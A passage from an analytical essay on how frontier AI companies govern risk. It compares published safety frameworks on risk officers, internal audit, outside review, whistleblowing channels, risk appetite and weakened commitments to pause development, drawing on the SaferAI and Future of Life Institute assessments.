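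The industry's own guidance is looser. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a company may list its commitments on internal compliance where feasible and where other documents don't already cover them. It should specify its oversight mechanisms "as appropriate". A company could follow this advice without mentioning a chief risk officer or internal audit.

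### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, examined what companies had promised. It covered the 12 companies that had published a framework, as they had promised at the Seoul summit. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one.

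The team divided the four components of *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* into 65 criteria, each with a checklist. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the topic, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one, with intermediate scores of 25%, 75% and 90%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The team weighted the criteria by importance within each component, then weighted the four components equally. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing them (21%), treating them (41%) and governance (49%). The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%.

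On governance alone, the median score was 20%, and scores ranged from Cohere's 7% to Anthropic's 49%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion. It would score 75% for governance but 28% for risk analysis. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas good ways to analyse some AI risks may not exist yet. If that is right, most companies could improve their governance without waiting for new research, as Robinson and Ginns had argued. But the 75% may make the industry look better than it is. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 24 of the study's 65 criteria, and they may publish ambitious promises more readily because they face less pressure to act on them.

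Companies were better at explaining how they decide on a release than at saying who checks the decision. Nine of the 12 scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, but nine scored zero on having an executive risk officer and seven scored zero on internal audit. No company had a central team that clearly coordinated all its AI risk management. NVIDIA came closest. It scored 50% because it mentions teams with the authority to intervene but doesn't spell out their roles.

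Only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated risk committee of managers. Its Frontier AI Governance Board includes the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. G42 also promised yearly external audits of its compliance with the framework. It came second on governance with 38%. The study discloses that SaferAI, which rated the companies, had helped write G42's framework, so a relatively high score is unsurprising.

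Microsoft had the best score on internal audit, 50%, because its framework falls under its wider governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors would check that the AI safeguards work or only that staff followed the procedure. Microsoft was also the only company to explicitly designate risk owners, by delegating authority to specified kinds of senior executive.

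### Published promises and actual practice

A zero in this study means that a company's framework leaves out a practice, though the company may still have it. Schuett found in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, yet Amazon and Meta both scored zero on internal audit. They presumably have auditors, but their frameworks give those auditors no part in managing AI risk. The companies could cite the Frontier Model Forum's advice, which lets them cover governance in other documents. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices a company ought to document publicly. That seems fair for something as basic as who can stop a release.

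Scores can also be too high. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. The team also did not try to judge quality, so a company that promises an outside audit gets credit even if it then hires an auditor who knows little about AI.

Murray's role is another reason for caution. He co-wrote CLTR's follow-up, as well as SaferAI's assessment and the risk management framework from which SaferAI drew its criteria. The team published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it treated a company unfairly. But they cannot treat SaferAI's findings as independent confirmation of CLTR's diagnosis. The scores provide no evidence against the view that an AI company can manage risk well without a chief risk officer, because the criteria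 are based on the assumption that it needs one.

### Who decides and who can object

Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since that assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 and grades from a panel of seven experts. Only five of the nine had published a framework, and the panel gave Anthropic's a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The panel did its own grading, but the institute took the indicators for this part of the index from SaferAI and also drew on SaferAI's evidence. The shared indicators are therefore part of the reason when both assessments find the same gap.

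The table shows the arrangements these five companies describe. It is based on the index and, for Anthropic, also on the company's July 2026 policy.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who advises or challenges | Audit | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff and some outsiders comment on risk reports | Outside review of procedures about once a year | Receives risk reports and must approve some of them |
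| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Outside audits of security controls | Safety and Security Committee can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No specific body | None | No risk committee named |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed; a compliance function | None | Oversees compliance; power over releases unclear |
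| xAI | Not specified | No specific body | None | No oversight body named |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to the chief risk officer that Robinson and Ginns wanted. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, the officer approves decisions to develop or release AI models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and interprets the policy in doubtful cases. Stelling and colleagues, who scored an earlier version, could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second, and the current duties belong to both. Anthropic has met the request for a senior person with a clear mandate, but the officer approves releases jointly with the chief executive, and so shares responsibility for them and is badly placed to challenge them afterwards.

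Meta's framework refers to the board's oversight across "all lines of defense", so at least one frontier AI company uses the vocabulary of the three lines. Meta also has a Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out risk assessments and prepares the reports on them. However, the director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases. A bank supervisor would probably question this arrangement, because the director is supposed to challenge the Chief AI Officer's decisions.

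Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having this advisory group but only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, partly because leadership can also decide without involving it.

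The Future of Life Institute has called for an end to leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This goes further than the three lines model, which leaves the decision to management. By the 2024 report's standards, the lack of internal audit is the more obvious gap. OpenAI's board committee can reverse a release decision, which is more than most boards in the study had promised, but the framework gives the committee no internal auditor to check whether the group saw the right evidence or whether leadership had a good reason to overrule it.

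Google DeepMind has become harder to assess. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that might approve its plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 replaced them with a general reference to the appropriate governance function, and the Future of Life Institute found the same wording in version 3.1, from April 2026. The councils may still meet and work well, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who has the authority to stop a release.

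### Outside reviewers

None of the five companies gives internal audit a clear role in its framework. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not say that the reviewers will be independent of management or report to the board.

External checks have developed faster. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, the review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". In the invented launch described earlier, such a reviewer could confirm that the engineers ran their tests and that the right people signed the release without checking whether the reused prompts had made the tests worthless. Still, a yearly outside review of how a company manages risk is recognisably what Robinson and Ginns asked for. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires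 large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it. The Future of Life Institute lists SB 315 among state measures that are in force or due to take effect.

Anthropic also has a procedure for outsiders to review the substance of its risk reports. The company chooses the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, must approve them. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its survival should not depend on work for AI companies. Reviewers see almost everything removed from the public version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can disagree with the company's reasoning, conclusions or redactions.

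This could find faults that a procedural review misses. But Anthropic has to arrange it only if the trust asks, or if a report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the risk themselves. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

### Risk reports and staff concerns

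The 2024 report recommended a yearly resilience statement. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Much of each risk report covers the dangers of particular AI models, but the company must also describe notable cases in which its precautions differed from those in the previous risk report, and say where it missed its own safety goals.

Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version of the report, for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety. It shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. This safeguard is clever and takes little effort, but it depends on employees being willing to contradict their employer.

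In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU Code. Its *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so both companies now maintain one document for their own policy and another for regulators. Such documents can describe what a company plans to do, but a resilience statement would also have to report whether those plans worked.

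Protected reporting channels for staff are probably the most widely accepted of CLTR's requests, at least on paper. Anthropic employees can anonymously report possible breaches of its policy and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. Microsoft and xAI also scored 75% or more for their reporting arrangements in SaferAI's assessment.

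The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, out of nine companies, had published a full whistleblowing policy. Its panel also looked at how companies had treated people who spoke up, which their written promises did not reliably predict. Meta's framework promises confidential reporting and protection from retaliation, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. An employee deciding whether to report a problem will probably give that episode more weight than the framework.

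### Limits that an auditor could check

Companies have done least about the risk appetite statement. In SaferAI's assessment, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm would be too high. No company set a measurable limit for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that companies still rarely put numbers on their thresholds.

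Companies have also weakened some limits. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, it released a substantially different policy that no longer included a commitment to pause unilaterally, as Stelling and colleagues note. Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down alone may simply fall behind. The institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause, and one member thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

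Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause that just hands the lead to a less careful rival may not make anyone safer. But it makes the auditor's job much harder. Although she can establish whether a safeguard failed more often than the policy allows, she will struggle to judge whether a company was right to proceed because its competitors were about to do the same. Anthropic has responded to this difficulty by requiring explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed. In those cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone.
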